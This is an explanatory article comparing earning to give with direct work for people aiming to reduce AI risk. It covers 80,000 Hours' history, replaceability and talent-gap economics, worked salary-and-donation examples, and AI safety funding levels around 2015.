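# Earning to Give versus Direct Work in AI Risk Careers

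## What are earning to give and direct work?

Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate a substantial part of it. Direct work advances a cause through the job itself, such as research, policy, operations, management, or grantmaking (deciding which projects receive donated money). Both terms are common in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of them worry that people will use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, or that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended and escape human control. Someone who wants to spend a career reducing these risks can choose either option or combine them.

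Suppose two friends finish the same computer science degree. One joins a trading firm, earns $400,000 a year and gives $150,000 of it to a nonprofit that studies whether AI models deceive their users. The other works at that nonprofit as a researcher for $150,000 a year. The trader earns to give and the researcher does direct work. If the nonprofit has no other money for the post, the research depends on both of them, so asking what would have happened if either had chosen differently makes more sense than asking which one deserves the credit. Another donor might have paid, or the nonprofit might have found someone nearly as good.

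80,000 Hours, the career advice charity that did most to publicise earning to give, uses a stricter definition in *Earning to give*. The job must pay more than the one the person would otherwise have taken, and the person must believe it is morally neutral or positive. They typically donate 20 to 50 per cent of their salary to organisations they think are highly effective. A programmer who gives away a tenth of a salary they would have earned anyway is not earning to give under this definition.

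Direct work on AI risk includes technical research, policy work, training newcomers, running organisations and choosing grants. Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, test them for dangerous abilities, or work out what goes on inside them. Policy staff draft rules or advise the officials who do. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, taxpayers fund government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities support some of the research.

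Philanthropists pay for most of the nonprofit part, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest last updated on 1 November 2026, puts its AI safety donations at $409 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is next at $60 million. Many of these numbers are best guesses, but Coefficient Giving's lead is too large for that to matter much.

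Most of the money Coefficient Giving gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older documents use that name. It is also the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours, which is relevant when weighing that charity's advice on whether a field needs more donors.

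### Where the idea came from

Earning to give is older than the effective altruism movement. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached a version of it in the 18th century, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management partly to support Karl Marx. The reading list in the EA Forum's *Earning to give* includes a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik on why activists should consider making lots of money.

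Earning to give became more persuasive when donors had better guidance on how to spend the money. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund analysts, founded GiveWell to compare charities by what they achieve. Dylan Matthews, in *Join Wall Street. Save the world* (2013), described their aim as helping people decide where to give rather than how much. If one charity does many times as much good per dollar as another, a donor who chooses well can do a lot of good even on an ordinary professional salary. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 on that basis. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

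MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, originally as High Impact Careers, according to the EA Forum. The later name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) set out the full case for earning to give. He imagined a graduate called Sophie who could either work for a charity for $50,000 a year or take a job paying $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the other $100,000. Her donation would pay for two charity workers, including one to do the job she turned down. She could also give to whichever cause she thought best and switch if she changed her mind, whereas a charity worker who has spent ten years on poverty cannot easily move to green technology.

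The last part of the argument is about replaceability. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns one down, someone else will take it and do nearly as much good. In MacAskill's example, she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, so her own contribution is one life a week. But if she turns down a job in finance, the banker who takes it will probably donate very little.

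MacAskill then multiplied these considerations together. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the good done in the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway. Two times ten, divided by a half, makes 40. He called the inputs conservative, but the largest of them, the tenfold factor, compares a very good charity with a less good one. It doesn't apply to someone choosing between working for an AI safety organisation and donating to that same organisation, so for them the 40 falls to 4. If no other applicant could do any of the work, it falls to 2, and if the organisation cannot find suitable people to hire with the money, the donation does little good.

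So the argument assumed that charities were shorter of money than of people. MacAskill called the charitable sector "people-rich but money-poor" in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, an article for the news site Quartz. That may well have been true of international aid, the example he usually had in mind.

A lucrative job might itself do harm. In his paper, MacAskill ruled out "reprehensible" careers but defended some "morally controversial" ones, such as engineering at a petrochemical company, arguing partly that someone else would do the job anyway. 80,000 Hours has since dropped that position and recommends earning to give only in jobs that are socially neutral or positive. It cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of earning to give, as a warning.

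### How the idea became famous

80,000 Hours led its public launch in November 2011 with earning to give, in a campaign called "Banker vs. Aid Worker". Its launch notice (80,000 Hours, 2011) urged readers to become "an ethical banker" and suggested that a philanthropic banker's donations "might indirectly help ten times as many people" as a single aid worker. MacAskill debated the idea on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme with Ian Hislop, editor of the satirical magazine *Private Eye*.

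The presenter, John Humphrys, objected that on this logic everyone should become a banker and nobody should work for a charity. The answer in 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011) was that aid jobs were so competitive that a few more bankers would not cause a shortage of aid workers. That reply is fair for one more person, but it also shows how much the advice depended on a steady supply of good applicants.

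The idea made news partly because MacAskill's launch-day post, Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), appeared on the same day as a High Pay Commission report criticising executive salaries in the City of London. He argued that a banker could earn well over £6 million in a career and pay for several charity workers with half of it. The post also mentioned that some of 80,000 Hours' members, who then numbered just over 40, were pursuing influential jobs or research on neglected questions instead, but few people remembered that part. *Should students become bankers to end poverty* (2013), in the student newspaper The Mancunion, recalled that the argument had "shocked many" because public opinion was so firmly against banking.

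A second wave of attention came in 2013 with Matthews's Washington Post feature, which The Japan Times reprinted as *Join Wall Street, save the world* (2013). It opened with Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm so that he could give the money away. 80,000 Hours reported more than 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks, partly because of a talk in which the philosopher Peter Singer mentioned the charity.

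The New York Times columnist David Brooks replied that a person whose daily work is far from their ideals will drift towards the work: "You will become more hedge fund, less malaria." 80,000 Hours accepted that colleagues shape a person's values, and suggested choosing a firm with other altruistic people, keeping altruistic friends and publicly announcing donation plans. Neither side had much evidence about what happens to such donors over time. In the same response, the charity complained that people wrongly thought it believed earning to give was usually the best path.

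The charity had done much to cause that misunderstanding, as MacAskill later acknowledged. In a July 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, he wrote that it had initially relied "very heavily" on earning to give in its marketing. The idea was simpler and more memorable than the rest of its advice, and journalists liked it because it was controversial. He denied any intent to mislead, but regretted not foreseeing how well the idea would stick or that he would need to actively steer journalists away from it. He also conceded that the charity had once believed at least a large proportion of people should earn to give in the long term.

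People who knew the charity well were confused too. At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014, many attendees saw it primarily as an advocate of earning to give, according to its review covering 2014 and 2015, which it later included in 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. The charity thought this had put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

### The early case in AI risk

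*How can I reduce existential risk from AI* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012) sorted the ways to help into three kinds. Direct work addressed the problem itself, for example through technical research or political action. Strategy work meant finding out which direct work would help. "Meta-work" meant building up money, skills and supporters that would be useful whatever the strategy work found. One reason people worried about AI wanted donors was that money kept options open while researchers were still unsure which interventions would help. Muehlhauser wrote that the field needed many more people to make money for it, and sent readers who wanted advice to 80,000 Hours.

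He had a stake in the matter, since he ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which depended on donations and which he named as an obvious place to send them. But the field really was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that in 2014 almost all work on the risks of superintelligent machines took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. Sophie's $100,000 a year would have been nearly 6 per cent of that, but about 0.025 per cent of what Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

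There were also few donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the key early funders. GiveWell staff spoke with the Singularity Institute and with Tallinn as early as 2011, according to Open Philanthropy, but large grants did not follow for years. A person who earned to give in 2012 could therefore expect to fund work that nobody else would.

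MacAskill's picture of a sector with plenty of people fitted this field less clearly. Notes from a 2013 conversation, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), record that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, then still in development, had a board and one employee. Few experienced researchers were available to hire. AI risk lacked both money and people, and the early argument for donating mostly addressed the lack of money.

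### Mixing the two

Few people have to commit to either earning to give or direct work for life. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer whom 80,000 Hours long used as its example of earning to give, donated about half of his Google salary for years. In 2022 he left to work on a system that looks for new pandemics in wastewater. He and his wife, Julia Wise, still donate a significant share of their income, though much less in total, and they now expect most of the good they do to come from their jobs. Many staff at 80,000 Hours have pledged to donate a tenth of their pay. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* argues that people who already work on AI risk should donate to it too, since they are well placed to spot good opportunities.

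Donations also can't always substitute for direct work. The trader in the first example can pay for a researcher at a nonprofit, but usually can't pay for another government official or another safety engineer at an AI company. One exception is a research fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, whose backers include private donors, according to Manifund. For most posts in government and industry, though, the employer already has money for the salary and needs someone able to do the job.

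## How can a donation be compared with a year of work?

If a donation could pay for the work a person would otherwise do themselves, comparing the two options requires an exchange rate between dollars and months of effort. That rate depends on whether money or suitable people are scarcer. The choice is simpler for a government post that no donation can create, because the only question is whether to take the job or leave it to someone else.

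### When is a field short of people?

In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd counts a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker who has it "would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". Suppose AI safety researchers cost $150,000 a year. The field is short of researchers in Todd's sense if one more would advance it as much as another $800,000, but not if one more would advance it about as much as another $150,000, however good their work is.

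A production function, which is an economist's formula for turning inputs into output, shows how such a gap can arise. Let P be a field's yearly progress, L the number of researchers with the scarce skill, and M the money available for everything else, such as computing time, offices and staff who are easy to hire. Suppose that

P = M^a × L^b

The elasticity b measures how progress responds to the number of researchers. For example, 1 per cent more researchers produce about 0.5 per cent more progress if b is 0.5. The elasticity a measures how progress responds to money. In a field with L researchers and M dollars of funding, one more researcher raises progress by a fraction b/L and one more dollar raises it by a fraction a/M, so the researcher is worth (b/a) × (M/L) dollars.

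Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 50 researchers and $10 million of other money, and that a and b both equal 0.5. One more researcher is then worth about $200,000 a year. If their $150,000 salary has to come out of the same $10 million, the field ends up only about $50,000 better off. Now suppose donors raise the $10 million to $40 million, while the number of researchers and their ability stay the same. One more researcher is then worth about $800,000 a year, over five times the salary.

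Todd also stated his definition in terms of elasticities. A cause is talent-constrained when progress responds much more to extra talent than to the money needed to hire that talent at market rates. In the example, expanding the workforce by 1 per cent means hiring half a researcher, which costs $75,000 and adds 0.5 per cent to progress. Spending the same $75,000 on other things adds about 0.4 per cent when the field has $10 million, and less than 0.1 per cent when it has $40 million. Comparing a with b isn't enough to show whether a cause is talent-constrained, because they are equal in both cases.

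The formula assumes that organisations can't hire more researchers of the same quality for $150,000 each. If they could, no sensible organisation would give up more than $150,000 to get one, and the field could never be short of talent in Todd's sense. Much of the disagreement about talent gaps is over how far this assumption holds.

### One person's choice

Todd's definition describes a field, but someone choosing a career needs to know about their own case. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) gives a definition closer to the individual's decision. Under this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give.

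In a footnote, the charity pointed out a flaw in the definition. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser. Neither is very short of money, and each hire would add the same value, say $300,000 a year. The best candidates for chief operating officer could earn enough in business to donate $350,000 a year. The best community organisers could perhaps donate $10,000, because companies don't pay much for their skills. By the definition, only the second organisation is talent-constrained, even though both lose the same value while the job is unfilled. The definition mixes up how badly an organisation needs someone with how much that person could earn elsewhere. It leads to the right advice for each candidate, but it's a poor guide to which organisation has the worse shortage.

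For the individual, the useful number is the indifference amount: the donation an organisation would value as much as having that particular person work for it. It can be built up like this:

Indifference amount = (value of your work − your salary) − (value of the next-best hire's work − their salary)

The second bracket is zero if the organisation would otherwise leave the post empty. If the person could donate more than the indifference amount each year, the organisation would rather have the money.

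An applicant can ask the organisation how large a donation it would value as much as a year of their work, though the conversation may be awkward. The question needs careful wording, because a manager may quote the full value of the work and forget that, without the applicant, the organisation would save a salary and hire somebody else. A manager who is trying to recruit the applicant also has a reason to give a high figure. The answers are also guesses. According to Todd's 2015 article, 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors a similar question. The most cautious would have given up about £100,000 of funding a year to gain one very good researcher, while two named sums in the millions.

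Measuring in dollars also causes problems. An organisation with more money than it can use will name a huge indifference amount because another dollar does little for it, not because the applicant's work is valuable. A donor could also give to a different group. If that group would do twice as much with each dollar, a donation of $150,000 to it should count as $300,000 in the comparison. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* avoided dollars because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums. The 50 respondents who gave usable answers instead valued things in units of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme.

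### A worked example

The trader in the earlier example earns $400,000 and gives $150,000 a year to a nonprofit that studies deception in AI models. Suppose the nonprofit offers the trader a research job at $150,000. The numbers that follow are invented. The director thinks the trader's research would be as valuable as $500,000 a year in donations, and that the runner-up for the job would do research worth $400,000 a year at the same salary.

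The two salaries cancel out, so hiring the trader instead of the runner-up gains the nonprofit $100,000 a year. The trader's donation is worth $150,000, so the trader should carry on trading, even though their research would be worth more than three times their donation.

Small changes are enough to reverse this:

| What changes | Trader's work | Runner-up's work | Indifference amount | Donation | Better option |
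|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | Donate |
| The trader is a better fit | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Work |
| The runner-up is weaker | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Work |
| Nobody else is suitable | $500,000 | None | $350,000 | $150,000 | Work |
| The trader can give less | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Work |
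| Nobody else is suitable, but the trader can give far more | $500,000 | None | $350,000 | $400,000 | Donate |

The researcher's salary matters only if the post would otherwise stay empty, because hiring the trader then means the nonprofit spends $150,000 it would have kept. If the trader would still give away a tenth of their pay as a researcher, taking the job reduces their donations by $135,000 instead of $150,000.

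The table leaves out what happens to the runner-up. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd pointed out that taking a job frees the next candidate to do something else. If the runner-up also cares about AI risk and finds another post where they add $100,000 of value, the total gain from hiring the trader in the starting case becomes $200,000, and the trader should take the job. If the runner-up instead goes into an ordinary career and donates $10,000, the trader should still donate. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, noted that good posts may be limited, leaving the runner-up with nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that this would make the person who took the job more replaceable.

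Donations work in a similar way. If Coefficient Giving would have covered the nonprofit's costs anyway, the trader's money in effect pays for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $150,000 it saves, which may or may not be nearly as good.

The calculation changes more if the job is outside the nonprofit sector. Suppose a government institute offers the trader a similar post. Taxpayers would pay the salary, so the job would cost AI safety donors nothing. The runner-up may be a capable official with no special interest in AI risk, whose work is worth only $100,000 by the trader's standards. Hiring the trader instead would then add $400,000 in value. Todd made a version of this argument in the podcast, saying that a motivated person can get governments, universities or foundations to pay for their work even when donors in their own movement have no money to offer.

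The example also treats every year alike. At first, a new researcher may take up more of their colleagues' time than they save, while the nonprofit can spend a donation straight away. If someone needs several years of training, the value of their work also depends on what the field lacks when they finish. 80,000 Hours suggested looking 5 to 20 years ahead when investing in skills, but organisations often describe their needs over the next year or so.

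### How good is the next-best candidate?

The applicant probably knows less about the runner-up than about any other input. If the runner-up were 90% as good, as in MacAskill's example, the trader's $500,000 of research would bring a net gain of only $50,000.

Rob Wiblin tested this kind of assumption with a spreadsheet for 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). He drew imaginary applicants at random and measured the gap in ability between the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. An organisation with many applicants would then lose little if its top choice declined.

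He then tried a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people, much like the distributions of incomes and academic citations. The gap now grew as more people applied. A bigger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it's also more likely to contain somebody extraordinary. So the person who gets a job may be hard to replace even if hundreds applied.

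The growing gap is smaller than it sounds. A log-normal variable is the exponential of a normal one, so if the normal variable has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.3 makes the best applicant about 35 per cent more productive than the runner-up. In the trader's case, the runner-up's work would be worth about $370,000 and the gain would be $130,000, still a little less than the donation. Todd said in the podcast that "it wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one. At that ratio the gain is $250,000, which is more than the donation, so the trader should take the job.

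Wiblin was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He mentioned some evidence that output follows a normal curve even among doctors, but suspected that creative work such as research has a longer tail. Most people are also easier to replace than the model's top candidate, for two reasons. First, employers misjudge applicants, so the person they rank first may not be the best. When Wiblin added such errors to the model, the gaps between candidates shrank. Second, when an organisation hires ten people at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh candidates, which in his log-normal model was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Someone who only just gets into a large intake can therefore expect to be much easier to replace.

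### Why not just pay more?

If a nonprofit would give up $800,000 for a researcher, it could presumably offer the researcher some of that money as pay. Vipul Naik raised this objection in 2014, before Todd's article appeared. As the EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* summarises it, organisations that complain of a talent shortage might not be paying enough, although other considerations count against that explanation. The objection matters a great deal to someone considering earning to give, because if higher pay would bring in the missing people, the talent shortage is a shortage of money that donors can fix.

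Jon Behar's *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019) developed the point with ordinary labour economics. Behar proposed that an organisation should count as talent-constrained only if it can't readily hire the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". He cited a 2013 talk in which the activist Dan Pallotta said that the median Stanford business graduate earned $400,000 at age 38, while the average chief executive of a hunger charity earned $84,000. Few people will give up the difference of $316,000 a year, even if they care deeply about hunger.

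Low pay also affects who applies. Experienced people tend to have better-paid alternatives and are more likely to have children and mortgages. Behar thought this helped explain why effective altruist organisations struggled to find managers and policy experts while young graduates competed fiercely for junior jobs.

One reply is that skills take time to develop. Todd argued in 2015 that higher salaries wouldn't help AI safety research much, because it took many years to learn and few people were interested in it. Better pay should still draw more people into training, and funders can pay for fellowships, but neither will give the field more experienced researchers within a year. This reply is most convincing to people who expect dangerous AI soon, because they think there is less time to train researchers.

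Finding the right person also takes time that money doesn't easily replace. The charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) why it wasn't growing faster even though it had money to hire. CVs and interviews had predicted performance extremely badly, and some of its outstanding hires had looked borderline on paper. Senior staff had to run trials, train newcomers and check their work, and some hires took up more of that time than they saved. It could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search until the new hire started work.

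GiveWell found some work easy to buy, such as bookkeeping and simple web development, because it could describe the tasks clearly and judge candidates by their experience elsewhere. Its own research was hard to specify and resembled few other jobs. Much AI safety research is similar, though AI agents that can do some of it for a fee would weaken the argument that such work is hard to buy.

Another reply is that the best candidates don't care much about pay. Todd said in the podcast that people who care most about doing good tend to care least about money, so a large pay rise brings only somewhat better applicants. This is the weakest of the replies. Behar quoted GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky's observation that some people who are heavily committed to the mission still need substantially more pay than others. An organisation that has only ever offered modest salaries also won't hear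 much from people who ruled themselves out over pay.

Donations can improve job security as well as pay. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that experienced people need at least two years of secure funding, while one-year grants are common in philanthropy. GiveWell decided how hard to recruit based on its expected income over several years, and valued a dependable repeat donation far more than one it couldn't predict. A trader who commits to giving $150,000 a year for five years may therefore help a nonprofit hire in a way that a single gift of the same size would not.

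#### The problem of monitoring

Todd's most interesting reply, which he called especially uncertain, is in a footnote to his 2015 article. It applies the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a person who pays for work can't fully check that the worker is pursuing the same aim.

Suppose a donor hires good computer scientists who don't care about catastrophic risks from AI and asks them to research those risks. The questions are vague, progress is hard to see from day to day, and the researchers may struggle to guess which work the donor would find most important. They could produce clever papers that don't reduce the risks. The donor can write detailed contracts and pay for oversight, but both are expensive.

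The donor will therefore start by funding people they trust who share their aim. Once all those people have funding, the donor can either stop paying for work that is hard to check or spend far more to align other people's incentives with that aim. Either way, each further dollar achieves less, and another skilled person the donor trusts becomes worth much more than their salary.

This explains why a rich funder might leave money unspent while complaining that it can't find researchers. The argument applies best to open-ended research and strategy. Work that tests whether a model can carry out a specified dangerous task is easier to check, so a donor could more safely pay people who only want an interesting job. The argument is not a reason to underpay people who share the aim. As Behar pointed out, willingness to accept a low salary is a poor measure of altruism or suitability for a job.

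#### The cost of raising everyone's pay

An organisation that offers a new hire higher pay usually has to consider raising pay for its existing staff too. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person. If everyone earned $100,000 before, the new hire gets $110,000 and the other ten cost an extra $100,000 in total. Hiring the eleventh person therefore costs $210,000, about double the old salary.

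The example shows why the advertised salary understates the cost of competing for staff. But it can't explain the largest indifference amounts, because if the hire is worth $800,000, paying $210,000 is still an excellent deal. The deal gets worse only if the organisation has to raise pay much more. Tripling pay to attract one person would cost $2.3 million, with $300,000 going to the newcomer and an extra $200,000 to each of the ten existing staff. The organisation could avoid most of that cost by raising pay for one role only, but managers worry about resentment, and universities often have fixed pay scales.

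The replies show that higher pay fills talent gaps slowly and incompletely, but not that organisations already pay enough. 80,000 Hours itself advised any organisation short of people for a particular role to seriously consider raising the salary for it. So Naik's objection still partly holds, and donors could help close some of what looks like a talent gap by funding higher salaries.

### Short of both, or of neither

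An organisation can be short of people, money or both. An example on the EA Forum covers the simple cases, with two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and can't afford to hire the able people who have approached it. A donation does little for the first organisation but helps the second a lot.

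An organisation can also lack both money and skilled staff. 80,000 Hours described one whose simple plan was easy to expand but required many expensive staff with a rare skill. It would welcome a donor and a qualified applicant equally. Another organisation might have money and good applicants, but no manager with time to supervise new staff, or no clear idea of what to do next. An ordinary donation or hire would not help it much. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that they were in this position.

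The balance also differs by cause. Todd limited his 2015 argument to readers who thought they could do substantially more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest people. Cash transfers can absorb enormous sums and are easy to define, and a donor can check whether the money arrived. Malaria nets are similar. In the 2020 podcast, he put the cost of a net at about $5 and the yearly funding gap at GiveWell's recommended charities at roughly $100 million. He still thought a talented person might do more good in an aid ministry or a think tank, but someone with no special aptitude for those jobs could achieve a lot by donating.

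AI safety research has few tasks that a donor can buy by the unit like this, so it's more likely to run short of people while money is available. But money can also be the constraint. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It had a strong pool of applicants but thought it might not raise enough to hire or support as many researchers as it thought best. A fundraising appeal will stress the need for funds, but a trader who was no better at the research than those applicants would probably have helped more by donating than by applying.

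## Why did the advice turn towards direct work in 2015?

By mid-2015, 80,000 Hours no longer thought that earning to give, its best-known recommendation, suited most of its readers. MacAskill announced this in July in the 80,000 Hours post *only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*, where he also regretted the charity's early marketing. He had asked the team what portion of "altruistically motivated graduates from a good university" who were open to any career should "aim to earn to give in the long term", based on what would be best "at this point in time, and on the margin". MacAskill and Roman Duda answered 15 per cent, Benjamin Todd 20 per cent and Rob Wiblin 10 per cent.

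MacAskill called this "just a straw poll". The four people worked together, so their judgments were hardly independent, and he had no earlier poll to show how far their views had moved. The words "long term" also matter, because the charity still often recommended well-paid first jobs such as consulting, where a graduate could gain skills and contacts while donating.

Most of MacAskill's reasons were about money that had arrived or soon would. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and would need capable people to do this well. Some people who earned to give could already pay several other people's salaries. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were putting millions of dollars into AI risk research, which had been an extremely niche subject a couple of years earlier. Effective altruist organisations generally told 80,000 Hours that they lacked people more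 than money.

Another reason doesn't depend on how much money is available. Many people want to do good but don't want to leave well-paid jobs they like. They can donate without changing career, so someone willing to do any job should probably look for work that fewer people would take.

MacAskill added two caveats. People who thought cash transfers to the very poor were among the best uses of money should favour earning to give more than he did. And the shortage of people might be temporary, because AI risk research was so small that new activities could emerge and absorb much more money.

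### The case for more donors

A month later, Peter Wildeford (2015), in *a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, suggested a share closer to 50 per cent, and perhaps as high as 80 per cent. Wildeford, whose surname was then Hurford, compared the amount of donated money that each direct worker could put to use with the amount that each donor gave. If a worker can use W dollars a year and a donor gives D, the two sides balance when the share of people earning to give is

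W / (W + D)

His highest estimate used the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and room for about $5 million more in donations. His lowest used GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and the most cautious estimate of how much more it could spend. He also considered organisations such as MIRI, which use extra money mainly to hire people.

| Assumptions | A worker can use | A donor gives | Share earning to give |
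|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation, with donors giving what one survey found for 2013 | $2.5 million | $9,500 | 99.6% |
| GiveDirectly, with donors giving what they hoped to give within three years | $40,000 | $56,000 | 42% |
| Donations pay salaries, and donors are generous | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| Donations pay salaries, and 15% of people earn to give | $50,000 | $283,000 | 15% |

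Wildeford reported 29 per cent for GiveDirectly and over $330,000 for the donation in the last row, but his inputs produce the figures shown here. If donors give $50,000 each, the average worker would have to be able to use $200,000 for the percentage to reach 80.

The salary calculation is the most relevant to AI safety nonprofits, and it was a problem for 80,000 Hours. If 15 per cent of the movement had to pay for everyone else, each donor would need to give about $283,000 a year, but the charity's own survey had found an average donation of $13,000 for 2013. Wildeford also knew of projects that lacked money. He had tried three times to raise funds for a project, and each time the person he asked was surprised that nobody had funded it yet.

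But the formula is a strange guide to one person's career, because the share of people who should earn to give rises when each donor gives less. It balances a movement's budget on the assumption that the movement's own donors fund all its work. One commenter on the post, who agreed with much of it, expected up to half of effective altruists to work in politics, academia, journalism or foundations. Those people would neither give large sums nor need the movement's money, so the commenter lowered the estimate of how many should earn to give to between 25 and 50 per cent. Safety researchers at AI companies are in the same position.

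The formula also leaves out Good Ventures. A foundation that spent $600 million a year, roughly what Todd's later figures implied, could pay 12,000 people $50,000 each without any new donors. Wildeford accepted that large donors were a good argument for the other side. He also noted that his question was about the whole movement, while MacAskill's was about talented graduates who would take any job.

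Todd replied in the comments that Wildeford had picked the charities most able to absorb money. GiveWell recommends charities to donors, so it searches for ones where money is the main obstacle. Someone who started instead from GiveWell itself, or from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would find that it needed little extra money and conclude that most people should do direct work.

That deals with the 99.6 per cent but not with the salary calculation. On the salaries, Todd replied that the donors surveyed were at the start of their careers, some still students, and that many would eventually give $100,000 to $500,000 a year. If they did, 15 per cent would be about right, because the $283,000 each donor needs to give is near the middle of that range. His case therefore depended on young donors becoming much richer and staying generous.

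### Todd's argument about talent gaps

Todd expanded his reply into the November 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours that gave the definition of a talent-constrained cause. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective altruists had looked for good uses of money, so good uses of money were what they had found.
2. Most of the causes they already supported were shorter of skilled people than of money.
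3. Money was about to grow much faster than the number of people able to use it.
4. Fewer people should therefore earn to give, and more should learn the skills for direct work.

Effective altruism began with people asking how to spend money well. Todd doubted that they would have settled on the same causes if they had asked what job a talented young person should take. For example, a philanthropist can't easily buy better relations between the United States and China, but someone could join the foreign service and build expertise. This explains why effective altruists might have missed talent gaps, but it doesn't show that the gaps were large. Todd claimed only that areas like foreign policy looked promising.

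Todd had more evidence about the causes the movement already supported. GiveWell would recommend any new charity that met its criteria, giving its founder access to tens of millions of dollars. Most movement-building organisations said they struggled more with hiring than with fundraising. Todd's main exception was factory farming, where advocacy groups had keen volunteers but couldn't afford to employ them.

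Todd expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in "the next couple of years", since many had high earning potential but had only just started work. He also expected Open Philanthropy's grants to grow from several tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions over the same period. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. At a 5 per cent return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year.

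He knew of nothing that would increase direct work at a similar rate. Existing workers would gain experience, but new ones would need time to learn the skills and win funders' trust. He expected the imbalance to last because any donor can fill a funding gap once someone has found it, but a good team takes years to build.

80,000 Hours had an interest in this conclusion because it helps people change careers, and Todd wrote that the organisation could play a major role in filling talent gaps. He also listed points against his own view. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but filling a talent gap takes particular skills. A person can also give 30 per cent of their income to a cause much more easily than 30 per cent of their working time.

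### How much money did AI safety have in 2015?

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, to distribute to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that the institute had received over 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation. In July, the institute's leader, Max Tegmark, announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years.

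The applicants therefore got about 7 per cent of what they had asked for. According to Todd, Open Philanthropy had set its contribution at the amount needed to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. If so, plenty of people were willing to do the research, but the funders trusted few of them to do it well and rejected the other applications for that reason. The funders hadn't run out of money, since the institute had planned to spend only about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in this first round.

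Todd also said that the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had recently raised large academic grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill their posts. He knew of major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. He didn't name these funders, so readers couldn't check this. Other funders, he said, doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, and a new researcher could persuade them only by getting results.

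The field was still tiny. Tegmark's $7 million comes to about $2.3 million a year, not much more than the $1.75 million that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had together spent in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016) put total funding for the research at "well under $10 million a year". One well-paid programmer could have donated enough to keep a whole project going. Katja Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reported two grants worth $58,010 in total, enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016 with a little left over.

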